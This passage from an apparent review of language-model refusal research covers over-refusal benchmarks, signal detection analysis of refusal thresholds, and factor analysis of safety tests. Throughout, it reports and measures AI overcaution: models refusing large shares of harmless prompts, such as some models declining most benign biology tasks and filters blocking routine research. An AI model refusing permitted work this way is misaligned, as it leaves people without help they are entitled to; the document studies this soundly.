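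Claude models were among the strictest and Mistral models among the most permissive. Successive versions of Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer harmless prompts but answered more toxic ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro, by contrast, refused far more prompts of both kinds than Gemini 1.0 Pro. Most of these changes look like changes in refusal propensity.

GPT-4 Turbo is the clearest exception. It refused exactly as many harmless prompts as the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its refusal rate on toxic prompts was 34 points higher. A difference in readiness to refuse cannot explain that gap, so GPT-4 Turbo was probably better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an exception. It refused less than half as many harmless prompts as Claude 3 Opus, but its refusal rate on toxic prompts was only about one point lower.

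Cui and colleagues published refusal rates on all 80,000 prompts for 20 of the models. These rates have a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the same models' refusals of toxic prompts. The hard subset gives almost the same result, so the way they chose it probably did not produce the correlation.

A more serious limitation is that both measures are refusal rates. A model that responded to a toxic prompt with a careful, harmless answer would count as accepting it. The 0.89 is therefore strong evidence that models that refuse more of one kind of prompt also refuse more of the other, but weaker evidence that over-refusing models produce less harm.

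As in XSTest, instructions changed how often models refused both toxic and harmless prompts. A system prompt telling models to be helpful and safe raised the refusal rate of the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 35 points on toxic prompts and 55 points on harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points. A benign refusal rate therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, and may not be comparable with safety scores collected under a different system prompt.

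### The 2026 audit of refusal and harm

To measure harm directly, Al Hasan and Biswas ran their 21 open-weight models on OR-Bench, XSTest, BOLD and ToxiGen (a collection of statements about demographic groups), which produced more than 7.1 million replies. Two judge models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, labelled each reply as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts that received an unsafe answer, so a model can score well without refusing if its answers are safe.

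On OR-Bench, the rate of unsafe answers to toxic prompts had almost no correlation with the benign refusal rate (−0.032). Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of toxic ones, while the 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 had rates of 0.26% and 29.71%. Those two models fit a trade-off between the two rates, but Qwen 2.5 7B was low on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that one can infer essentially nothing about a model's vulnerability to harmful requests from its refusal rate.

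That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends heavily on one model. Airavata, a 7B model from India, refused 40.70% of harmless prompts, nearly four times as many as any other model, and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of toxic ones. Recalculating from the published table without Airavata changes the correlation to −0.40, so among the remaining models, those that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer unsafe answers. With only 20 models left, a correlation of this size could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08).

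Disagreement between the judges may also have weakened the published correlation. The benign refusal rates they measured correlated at 0.990, but the harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. The judges disagreed mostly about replies with partial disclaimers or indirect help. Random error in a measure pulls its correlations towards zero, so the true correlation is probably stronger than the published one.

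*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a similarly weak relation in a larger pool. Across 72 models controlling a robotic health attendant, the rank correlation between violation rates and refusal rates on matched harmless instructions was −0.099. The models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average, and 44 of them refused fewer than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, more than other Claude models, so a developer's newer models do not always refuse less.

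The OR-Bench correlation is compatible with these two weaker ones. Models that refuse more toxic prompts tend to refuse more harmless ones, but how much harm a model does also depends on what it writes when it answers.

Al Hasan and Biswas also report that refusal habits are more stable within model families than between them, but their evidence is limited. The small Llama models' benign refusal rate on ToxiGen was 6.6% for Llama 2, 17.1% for Llama 3 and 8.6% for Llama 3.1. The difference between the Llama and Qwen families was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

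### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The easiest way to detect refusals is phrase matching, in which a program searches replies for wording such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The program sometimes counts a helpful reply as a refusal, as it did when a user asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster and the model said it was sorry to hear about the hamster before helping. Phrase matching can also miss a refusal in which the model calls a question harmful and changes the subject.

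A judge model can read the whole reply, but it also makes errors. Röttger and colleagues compared both methods with their own labels on the safe XSTest prompts. The table shows the percentage of full and partial refusals each method found for three of the models.

| Model | Human labels | Phrase matching | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 59.6 | 48.4 | 36.0 |
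| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 18.8 | 15.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 6.4 |

All three methods rank the five tested models in the same order, but the rates differ widely, mainly because the GPT-4 judge missed most partial refusals. The rates were closer on OR-Bench. For each of the six models that Cui and colleagues checked, phrase matching gave a refusal rate 0.2 to 5.5 points lower than GPT-4 did. The near-perfect agreement between the judges in the 2026 audit suggests that newer judge models are fairly consistent on this task.

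Some researchers still use simpler methods. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares only the opening of each reply with a list of standard refusals, so a reply that apologises and then answers in full counts as a refusal.

Partial answers are harder to classify because whether they count as refusals depends on the definition. Llama 2 without a system prompt refused 14.0% of safe XSTest prompts if only full refusals count, and 29.6% if partial ones do too. Cui and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it offers an alternative without answering the question. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, also counts replies that redirect the user to another topic. OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages models to offer alternatives when they decline, so a narrow definition could make newer models look less prone to refusal than they are. Cui and colleagues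 call refusal a "false binary" and recommend finer categories.

Combining harmless and toxic prompts in one score can also hide refusal propensity, which only the harmless prompts can show. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page scores 26 models on 150 prompts of each kind, with a point for answering a harmless prompt or refusing a toxic one. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B both scored 0.50, which a model would get by either refusing everything or answering everything.

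### Disputed labels

A benign refusal rate is accurate only if the prompts are correctly judged to be harmless. Cui and colleagues checked their three-model vote against human labels on 100 prompts. The vote was 93% accurate, compared with 94% for one of the researchers and 71 to 78% for three hired workers. For example, the workers marked a question about controversial ways to get rich quickly as illegal, although cryptocurrency speculation would be an acceptable answer. These accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because the reference labels came from a majority vote that included the models and people being tested.

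From this check, Cui and colleagues estimated that 1.8% of the prompts that pass moderation are harmful, or about 1,440 of the 80,000. These don't seem to have collected in the hard subset, although a filter that selects refused prompts would tend to put them there. Two experts reviewed 1,319 hard prompts and flagged only 38 between them. The researchers judged most of the 38 to be difficult but not unsafe, and about nine to be debatable, such as a question about legal ways to bypass customs.

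Models disagree about the labels more than these experts did. Cui and colleagues considered using Claude 3 Opus as a moderator but rejected it because it labelled so many prompts toxic. It agreed with Llama 3 70B on only 56% of prompts, while GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B agreed on 82%. Some of Claude's refusals may therefore reflect a stricter policy on harm that a developer could defend, rather than a failure to understand the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88% of the hard subset even though it was one of the moderators, so a model may judge a prompt harmless and still refuse to answer it.

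### Tests for particular fields

General tests can miss refusals that matter in a particular field. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated 31,920 harmless health prompts for *Health-ORSC-Bench*, covering seven categories, including self-harm and medical misinformation, and varied how ambiguous the user's intent was. They tested 30 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, and found that safety-focused models often refused up to 80% of the "Hard" prompts. Larger frontier models such as GPT-5 refused more than smaller models or models such as Qwen-3-Next that use only part of their network for each word.

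Zhang and colleagues also score safe completions, so their test distinguishes a model that sends every worried user to a helpline from one that also explains the symptoms. These results are more relevant to a hospital choosing a model than a general rate of refusing harmless requests. However, a health test alone would be a poor basis for explaining why scores on crime, abuse and bias are correlated.

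### How well the tests agree

If refusal propensity is a single quantity, different over-refusal tests should rank models in roughly the same order. Deniz and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare four existing tests with the newly written harmless prompts in SSP-Bench. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Existing test | Kendall's tau with the new prompts |
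|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 0.60 |
| WildGuard (harmless part) | 0.44 |
| OKTest | 0.38 |
| XSTest | −0.16 |

The study covered 24 models, but the over-refusal comparison reports 190 pairs, the number that 20 models would form. OR-Bench and the new prompts ranked about 80% of the pairs in the same order. For XSTest the figure was about 42%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance, though the difference could easily be accidental (p = 0.33).

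The XSTest result probably says more about scoring than about refusal. The existing scores come from aiXamine, which also credits refusals of XSTest's unsafe prompts, so a model that refuses readily regains some of the marks it loses on the safe ones. Al Hasan and Biswas counted refusals of safe XSTest prompts separately, and their published rates for the 21 models have a rank correlation of about 0.73 with the same models' benign refusal rates on OR-Bench. (This is Spearman's correlation, which usually gives larger values than Kendall's tau.)

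Some models refuse harmless requests much more often on one test than on another, even when scoring is consistent. The table shows benign refusal rates from the 2026 audit. Every XSTest rate in the published version is a whole multiple of 1/450, which suggests that Al Hasan and Biswas divided by all 450 prompts. The XSTest rates here are calculated from the 250 safe prompts instead.

| Model | OR-Bench | XSTest | ToxiGen | BOLD |
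|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 2.8% | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| Teuken 7B | 4.6% | 20.0% | 32.3% | 1.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 16.0% | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 7.6% | 17.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Airavata refused the most prompts on OR-Bench, but 13 of the other 20 models refused more than it did on XSTest. Qwen 2.5 7B had low refusal rates on all four tests.

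Models with similar overall refusal rates can also refuse different kinds of prompts. On the full OR-Bench set, Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 5.2% of prompts and Qwen 1.5 72B refused 5.1%. Gemini refused 53.6% of the sexual prompts and no more than 6.8% in any other category, while Qwen's rates ranged from 2.0% to 10.5% across categories. Gemini's high refusal rate on sexual prompts would affect its score on a toxicity test with many such prompts, but not on a test about fraud.

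A single number for refusal propensity therefore separates models that refuse a lot from those that refuse very little reasonably well, but it is not suitable for ranking the models in between. A better estimate would combine harmless prompts from several tests, use the same judge and definition of refusal throughout, and keep a separate rate for each topic. Researchers should also repeat the analysis with each test separately. If two safety scores stop correlating after adjusting for OR-Bench refusals but still correlate after adjusting for XSTest refusals, the correlation may come from models' reluctance about particular topics rather than a general readiness to refuse.

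## Separating readiness to refuse from recognition of harm

A model may refuse a harmless request because it refuses readily or because it mistakes the request for a harmful one. These two causes can be measured separately with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals. In this theory, each request provides some evidence of harm, and the model refuses when that evidence exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests provide more evidence on average, but some harmless requests provide more than some harmful ones. For example, a gardener's question about killing weeds may look more dangerous than a well-disguised question about poisoning a neighbour.

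### Threshold and recognition

Suppose the evidence from harmless requests follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evidence from harmful requests follows a curve of the same width with a higher mean. The distance between the two means, written d′ ("d-prime"), represents harm recognition. The threshold represents refusal propensity, and a lower threshold means more refusals. The table compares three invented models.

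| Model | d′ | Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 0.62 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 0.62 |
| C | 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 7% | 0.87 |

Model A's threshold lies 1.5 standard deviations below the centre of the harmful curve, so A refuses 93% of harmful requests. The same threshold is only 0.5 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve, so A also refuses 31% of harmless requests. A test containing only harmful requests would give A and C the same score, although A refuses more than four times as many harmless requests as C.

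An evaluator has to infer a model's recognition of harm and its threshold for refusing from its refusal rates. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act, gives the standard formulas. In these formulas, H is the refusal rate on harmful requests, F is the refusal rate on harmless ones, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left.

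d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The second quantity, c, is the signed distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two centres. A negative value means the model leans towards refusing. For model A, z(0.93) is about 1.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5. For B, c is 0.5, and for C it is 0.

These assumptions also support using the benign refusal rate to measure refusal propensity. F depends only on how far the threshold lies above the harmless centre, which is why B and C both refuse 7% of harmless requests even though they differ in how well they recognise harm. The argument is weaker for over-refusal tests, where poor recognition also raises F.

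### What Youden's J combines

Youden's J is H minus F. It is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds at the same rate. A model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything therefore both score 0, which makes J a useful check on indiscriminate models.

J depends on the threshold as well as on recognition, though. For a given d′, it peaks when the threshold is at the midpoint and falls as the threshold moves away in either direction. A and B both score 0.62 because their thresholds are equally far from the midpoint, on opposite sides. A model with the same recognition and a threshold at the midpoint would score 0.68. With a threshold of −1, it would refuse nearly all harmful requests and 84% of harmless ones, and its J would be only 0.16.

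In the XSTest results for Mistral 7B, counting full refusals only, the safety system prompt raised J from 0.23 to 0.78, but part of that gain came from a lower threshold for refusing rather than better recognition of harm. By the formulas above, d′ rose from about 1.7 to 2.5, while c fell from about 1.6 to 0.1. Lowering the threshold alone, with d′ still at 1.7, would have raised J to about 0.55.

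### The pattern across models

If models differ only in threshold, safety scores and over-refusal rise together. If they differ mainly in recognition and keep their thresholds near the midpoint, safety rises as over-refusal falls. For example, raising d′ from 2 to 3 increases refusals of harmful requests from 84% to 93% and cuts refusals of harmless ones from 16% to 7%. If a developer instead left the threshold where it was, as in the step from B to C, only refusals of harmful requests would change.

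Real models differ in both threshold and recognition. Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c, so the covariance of z(H) and z(F) across models equals the variance of c minus a quarter of the variance of d′. The correlation is positive when the standard deviation of c is more than half that of d′. A strong positive correlation, such as the 0.89 on OR-Bench, therefore means that differences in threshold affect refusal rates more than differences in recognition do, though the models may still differ in how well they recognise harm.

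*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) estimated discriminability (d′) and response bias (c) for 13 models. It tested each model with 72 system prompts that varied in their main instruction (such as to answer, refuse or ask for clarification) and in how clearly they stated it. The average d′ ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5. The models also differed greatly in c.

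Changing the system prompt mostly moved the threshold, c. All 13 models had a lower c when instructed to refuse than when instructed to answer. After allowing for the other influences, the type of instruction accounted for about 29% of the remaining variation in c but only 8% of that in d′. Clearer instructions also made models more willing to refuse but had no reliable effect on d′.

The values for individual models are less certain than the effect of the prompts. Ten open-weight models answered 850 requests each, but Gemini, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 28 to 30. A small judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, first classified the replies, and the final labels matched a human rater's on 72 of 105 replies from these three models. The analysis also counted clarifying questions and safe partial help as non-refusals, so a model that handled a harmful request this way would appear to have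 missed the harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth caution that d′ describes how refusals differ between safe and unsafe requests and does not directly measure whether the model recognises harm.

### RefusalBench

In May 2026, the company Applied Scientific Intelligence published *RefusalBench*, which tests whether models refuse more often as biological risk increases. Its 141 prompts form 47 matched triples, all on protein design and related tasks. Each triple keeps the task the same but changes the biological target from benign to borderline to dual-use. This keeps a model's tendency to refuse certain tasks from being mistaken for sensitivity to risk.

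The developers ran 19 models five times on each prompt, and a panel of judge models classified the replies. The headline figures count both open refusals and deflections. Across all the models, the refusal rate was 20.0% for benign prompts, 33.6% for borderline prompts and 41.8% for dual-use prompts. A separate positive-control set contains 15 requests that any working safeguard should block, each with an explicit harmful aim and no legitimate research purpose.

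The table shows eight of the models. The published J is the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate. The d′ values are new calculations from the same two rates, with a small standard correction that keeps d′ finite when a rate is 0% or 100%.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Positive controls refused | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 0.038 | 0.3 |
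| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.234 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.667 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100.0% | 0.298 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100.0% | 0.787 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.379 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.004 | 0.4 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate, 94.6% across the three levels of risk, but its J is close to zero because it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. Llama 3.3 70B's J is also close to zero, because it refused almost nothing. Grok 4.20 has the highest J, although it ranks seventh by overall refusal rate.

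Across all 19 models, the standard deviation is about 1.6 for the refusal threshold c and 1.1 for sensitivity d′, so both vary widely, but thresholds vary more. Benign and dual-use refusal rates have a rank correlation of about 0.88, nearly the same as for OR-Bench, mostly because some models refuse a great deal and others hardly anything. Among the seven models that refused more than 80% of dual-use prompts, benign refusal rates ranged from 3.0% to 91.5%, and the models that refused more dual-use prompts did not reliably refuse more benign ones.

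J fell by 65% from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, which the developers describe as a loss of calibration. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. But both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the data cannot show whether the model got worse at recognizing harm or only became readier to refuse. If d′ had stayed at 3.3 and only the threshold had dropped, Opus 4.7 would still have refused more than 99.9% of dual-use prompts. In both cases more legitimate requests are refused, but a developer could correct a low threshold without teaching the model anything new about biology.

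### Which refusals count as correct

J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success. But the dual-use prompts in *RefusalBench* keep their legitimate research context, so an expert might reasonably want a model to answer some of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17.0% of these prompts but 96.0% of the positive controls, which are openly harmful requests. When the positive controls replace the dual-use prompts as the harmful class, its J rises from 0.132 to 0.922. GPT-5.4 Mini's J falls from 0.379 to 0.064 because the model rarely refused the positive controls.

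The project's public leaderboard calculates J from the positive controls, which gives Grok 4.20 a score of 0.97 instead of 0.787. The page describes this version as the paper's headline metric, but the paper uses the dual-use version as its primary metric. The positive controls have a clearer correct answer, but there are only 15 of them, and their wording differs from that of the benign prompts, so a model could pass by reacting to obviously malicious phrasing. The matched dual-use prompts are a harder test of sensitivity to risk, but their correct answer is more open to dispute.

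Scoring replies only as refusals or non-refusals also hides partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial help with omissions or caveats on 64.3% of dual-use prompts, and all of these replies count as failures to refuse. Some may have left out the dangerous part, which is the aim of safe-completion training, while others may have added a disclaimer to a usable procedure. The developers have not yet analysed the content of these replies, so J could understate or overstate the model's caution.

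Many refusals may come from a filter rather than the model. Every Claude refusal on the positive controls was a content-filter block, and 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals on the main prompts had the same recorded reason, a safety policy. When the developers tried four system prompts, ranging from none to an instruction to refuse when in doubt, Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate varied by only 5.6 points. Amazon Nova Pro's rose from 0% to 86.7% with the instruction to refuse. Since a third of the prompts were benign, Nova must have refused at least 60% of the benign ones. Nova's threshold evidently depends on its instructions, while the Claude results look more like the effect of a fixed filter in front of the model.

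Applied Scientific Intelligence also builds AI agents for biology, so it benefits when models refuse less biological work. This interest is a reason to examine choices such as which prompts the developers labelled benign, though it does not change the refusal counts. The paper also gives two slightly different ranges for strict refusal rates, 0.1% to 94.6% in the abstract and 0.6% to 94.9% in one passage of the body. Its definition of a strict refusal varies, which may explain the difference. The difference is too small to affect the ranking of Kimi or Grok.

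The leaderboard has since added Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of benign prompts and all dual-use ones. Its benign refusal rate would fall between those of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although two of the three judges had changed by then.

### Evidence from other biology tests

A larger test gives some of the same models very different results. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had experts write 398 biology prompts that models should refuse for general users and 144 that they should answer. They ran 52 models ten times on each prompt. Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts and about 2% or less of the harmless ones, so its near-total refusal on RefusalBench seems to depend on that test's prompts or set-up. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 94.1% of the dangerous prompts and 10.6% to 13.7% of the harmless ones, for a J of 0.80 to 0.84. Grok 4.20 had a slightly lower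 J of 0.76 to 0.78, which reverses the two models' order on RefusalBench.

In *BioTIER*, differences in refusal threshold again seem to explain most, but not all, of the variation in refusals. The first principal component, with 61% of the variation, was how often each model refused. Stricter models also tended to refuse nearly all the prompts that more lenient models refused, plus others. Signal detection theory predicts this nesting if all the models rank requests by apparent harm in roughly the same order. Grok 4.20, however, refused a rather different set of prompts from models with similar refusal rates. The second component, with 10% of the variation, separated models that also refused conceptual questions from those that refused mainly practical ones. Anthropic's models refused more of the conceptual questions.

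Marshall and colleagues also found an apparent improvement in recognition. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its results on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points. They take this as evidence that a model can become safer without becoming less useful. That was true in practice, at least on these prompts, but a lower threshold for refusing could have produced the same change. If the model had originally refused 0.2% of harmless prompts, lowering the threshold enough to match the July result would have raised that figure to only 1.6%. When a model refuses almost no harmless prompts, a test needs harder harmless prompts, or more of them, to distinguish better recognition from a lower threshold. Almost all of Gemini's July refusals came from API safeguards, which had blocked nothing in May.

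The meaning of "recognition" also depends on where a test puts the evidence of harm. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden biological hazard. The routine tasks often contained alarming technical words, while the hazardous tasks mostly avoided them, and an agent had to analyse attached data to find the danger. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. The two rates correlated at 0.91, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often, which gives a negative J.

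These results are consistent with a threshold applied to the wording of a request. Wintermute and colleagues, some of whom work at the biology software company LatchBio, give a similar explanation, tracing most of the refusals to providers' filters. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. Because a filter blocks a task before the agent can inspect the data, these refusal rates are weak evidence of whether the underlying model would have recognised the hazard. Newer systems may do better, as LatchBio reports that Grok 4.6 has the best result so far on a weighted sum of hazardous tasks refused and routine tasks completed.

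## Factor analysis of safety benchmarks

Comparing refusals of harmful and harmless prompts can show how a model behaves on one test. To test whether several safety benchmarks measure the same trait, researchers use factor analysis, which infers common factors from the correlations among scores. In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues published the largest such analysis so far, covering eight safety benchmarks and 192 models.

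### From replies to abilities

The analysis starts from item-level data, a table with a row for each model, a column for each prompt and a 1 or 0 in each cell. Published averages are not enough, because they don't show which prompts a model passed. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) explains that researchers can use such data to check whether a benchmark measures the intended ability or something irrelevant, such as question format.

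Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one reply from each model to each prompt. A reply scored 1 if it was the kind the benchmark rewards, which is generally a refusal on the tests of harmful requests, an answer on the hard subset of OR-Bench, and a true statement on TruthfulQA. They dropped prompts on which every model got the same score, since these cannot help tell models apart, and prompts that went unanswered. This left 5,067 of the original 5,255 prompts.

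The next step is to fit an item response theory (IRT) model, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The two-parameter version, or 2PL, gives the probability that a model passes a prompt:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. Discrimination determines how quickly that chance changes as ability rises or falls from that point. If a prompt has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 pass it 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. If its discrimination is only 0.5, they pass it 38%, 50% and 62% of the time, so a pass is much weaker evidence of a model's ability.

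θ, traditionally called "ability", measures only a model's tendency to give the rewarded response. On a test of harmful requests, a difficult prompt is one that only the strictest models refuse. A high θ on such a test can therefore reflect either readiness to refuse or good recognition of harm.

A computer program estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together. When there are few models, a prompt can happen to divide them perfectly, with all the stronger ones passing and all the weaker ones failing, which makes the best-fitting discrimination infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore built in an assumption that extreme values are unlikely. To check that this helped, they split the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating prompts using one half and measured their discrimination again in the other. The HarmBench prompts kept 76% of their discrimination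 with the assumption, compared with 38% without it.

IRT usually ranks models much as a plain average does. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the 2PL to six safety benchmarks and found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between ability and the ordinary score. The two methods differ most in how far apart they place the top models. On Anthropic Red Team, a benchmark of 1,000 hostile conversations, 67 of the 77 models scored above 0.95, but their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Scores of 0.957 and 0.999, which correspond to 43 failures and one failure, could be almost five units apart in ability, so the extra spread depends on a small number of replies.

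*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested item response theory on simulated data in 18,000 conditions. The estimation techniques that can handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Safety studies often have both problems. The comparison between benchmarks is probably less vulnerable than the estimates for single prompts, because each ability estimate summarises hundreds of replies.

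### Choosing the number of factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate 2PL to each of the eight benchmarks to estimate each model's ability on that benchmark. Of the 192 models, 169 had replies for all eight benchmarks. The researchers dropped another 35 because a judge had failed to mark at least one reply, leaving 134 for the factor analysis.

Eight benchmarks form 28 pairs, which gives 28 correlations to explain. Factor analysis finds the loadings that best reproduce them. The researchers allowed the factors to correlate because, for example, a strict model might also tend to be truthful.

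Extra factors always improve the match, so an analyst needs a rule for when to stop. The study used three:

- RMSEA measures how badly the model reproduces the observed correlations. Researchers usually regard a value below 0.06 as a close fit.
- CFI compares the model with one in which all the benchmarks are unrelated. The usual minimum is 0.95.
- Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it is stronger than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

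One factor explained 47% of the variance in the abilities and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, but their CFI of 0.88 was too low. Three explained 77% and had a CFI of 0.97. Parallel analysis supported three factors when it used the study's method of factor analysis, but two when it used principal components. RMSEA never fell below 0.06 for any number of factors the researchers tried.

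The three-factor model's good fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because with eight benchmarks the model has 21 free loadings to fit 28 correlations.

As a check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted statistical models with one to four dimensions directly to the individual replies, rather than using the eight separate abilities. They estimated each prompt's properties from four-fifths of the language models, then calculated the probability of the remaining fifth's replies. The table shows the results. The last column is a new calculation of the geometric mean probability per mark, found by dividing the held-out log-likelihood by the number of marks (677,370) and exponentiating.

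| Dimensions | Held-out log-likelihood (higher is better) | BIC (lower is better) | Average probability given to the actual mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | 582,104 | 66.0% |
| 2 | −266,803 | 570,869 | 67.4% |
| 3 | −260,009 | 573,025 | 68.1% |
| 4 | −257,724 | 582,976 | 68.4% |

BIC, which penalises a model for its number of parameters, is best at two dimensions. Prediction keeps improving up to four, though the gains shrink quickly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that there are at least two factors and use the third to describe some additional structure. The last column shows that extra dimensions improve the prediction of any one mark only slightly, though the difference is consistent over hundreds of thousands of marks.

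### The three factors

The researchers named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The table shows which benchmarks belong to each factor and how the researchers scored the replies.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Marking method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Judge model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Judge model trained for the task | Refusal strictness |
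| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in unusual styles | Judge model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Judge model | Refusal strictness, in the opposite direction |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Safety classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |
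| Health-ORSC | Handling borderline health prompts | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |

Refusal strictness is the best-supported factor. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so they rank models in nearly the same way. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are −0.77 and −0.67, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A single dimension fitted to all the replies had average loadings of 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. The opposition between the first two benchmarks and OR-Bench-Hard is therefore the strongest pattern in the suite.

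These signs are what the refusal explanation predicts. Differences in harm recognition alone would have given all three benchmarks loadings in the same direction.

The three correlations also roughly indicate how much the benchmarks have in common. If a single factor links them, each correlation is the product of the two benchmarks' loadings on it, and the factor's share of the variation in OR-Bench-Hard is 0.77 × 0.67 / 0.89, or about 58%. The remaining 42% must come from something else, such as measurement error, reluctance about particular topics or differences in recognition. Testing whether HarmBench and SORRY-Bench would still agree among models that over-refuse equally often requires a partial correlation instead.

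The opposition between the two kinds of test may also depend on the prompts, since OR-Bench-Hard contains only requests that several large models had refused. The opposition did not appear among the 72 models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. Claude, GPT-5 and the better Gemini models had the fewest violations there, but they refused harmless instructions at rates similar to or lower than those of much less safe models, so they were not avoiding violations by refusing indiscriminately.

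The truthfulness and refusal strictness factors are almost uncorrelated (0.01). However, AHB, which is grouped under refusal strictness, and TruthfulQA, which is grouped under truthfulness, correlate at −0.56. If each benchmark measured only its own factor, their correlation would be close to zero, so at least one of them must depend on more than the factor it is grouped under.

The third factor rests mainly on one correlation, 0.58 between AdvBench and Health-ORSC. This factor correlates at 0.65 with the refusal strictness factor, so the two overlap considerably.

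In a plain-language post about the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that they chose the names by looking carefully at the loadings, and that the names need more validation.

### Could the marking methods explain the factors?

The last two columns of the table match closely. The study used judge models to mark all four benchmarks in the refusal strictness group, and used phrase matching only for the two that define contextual harm. The truthfulness group contains the only two benchmarks marked by a classifier or by similarity to reference answers. The factors might therefore partly reflect how the study marked the replies.

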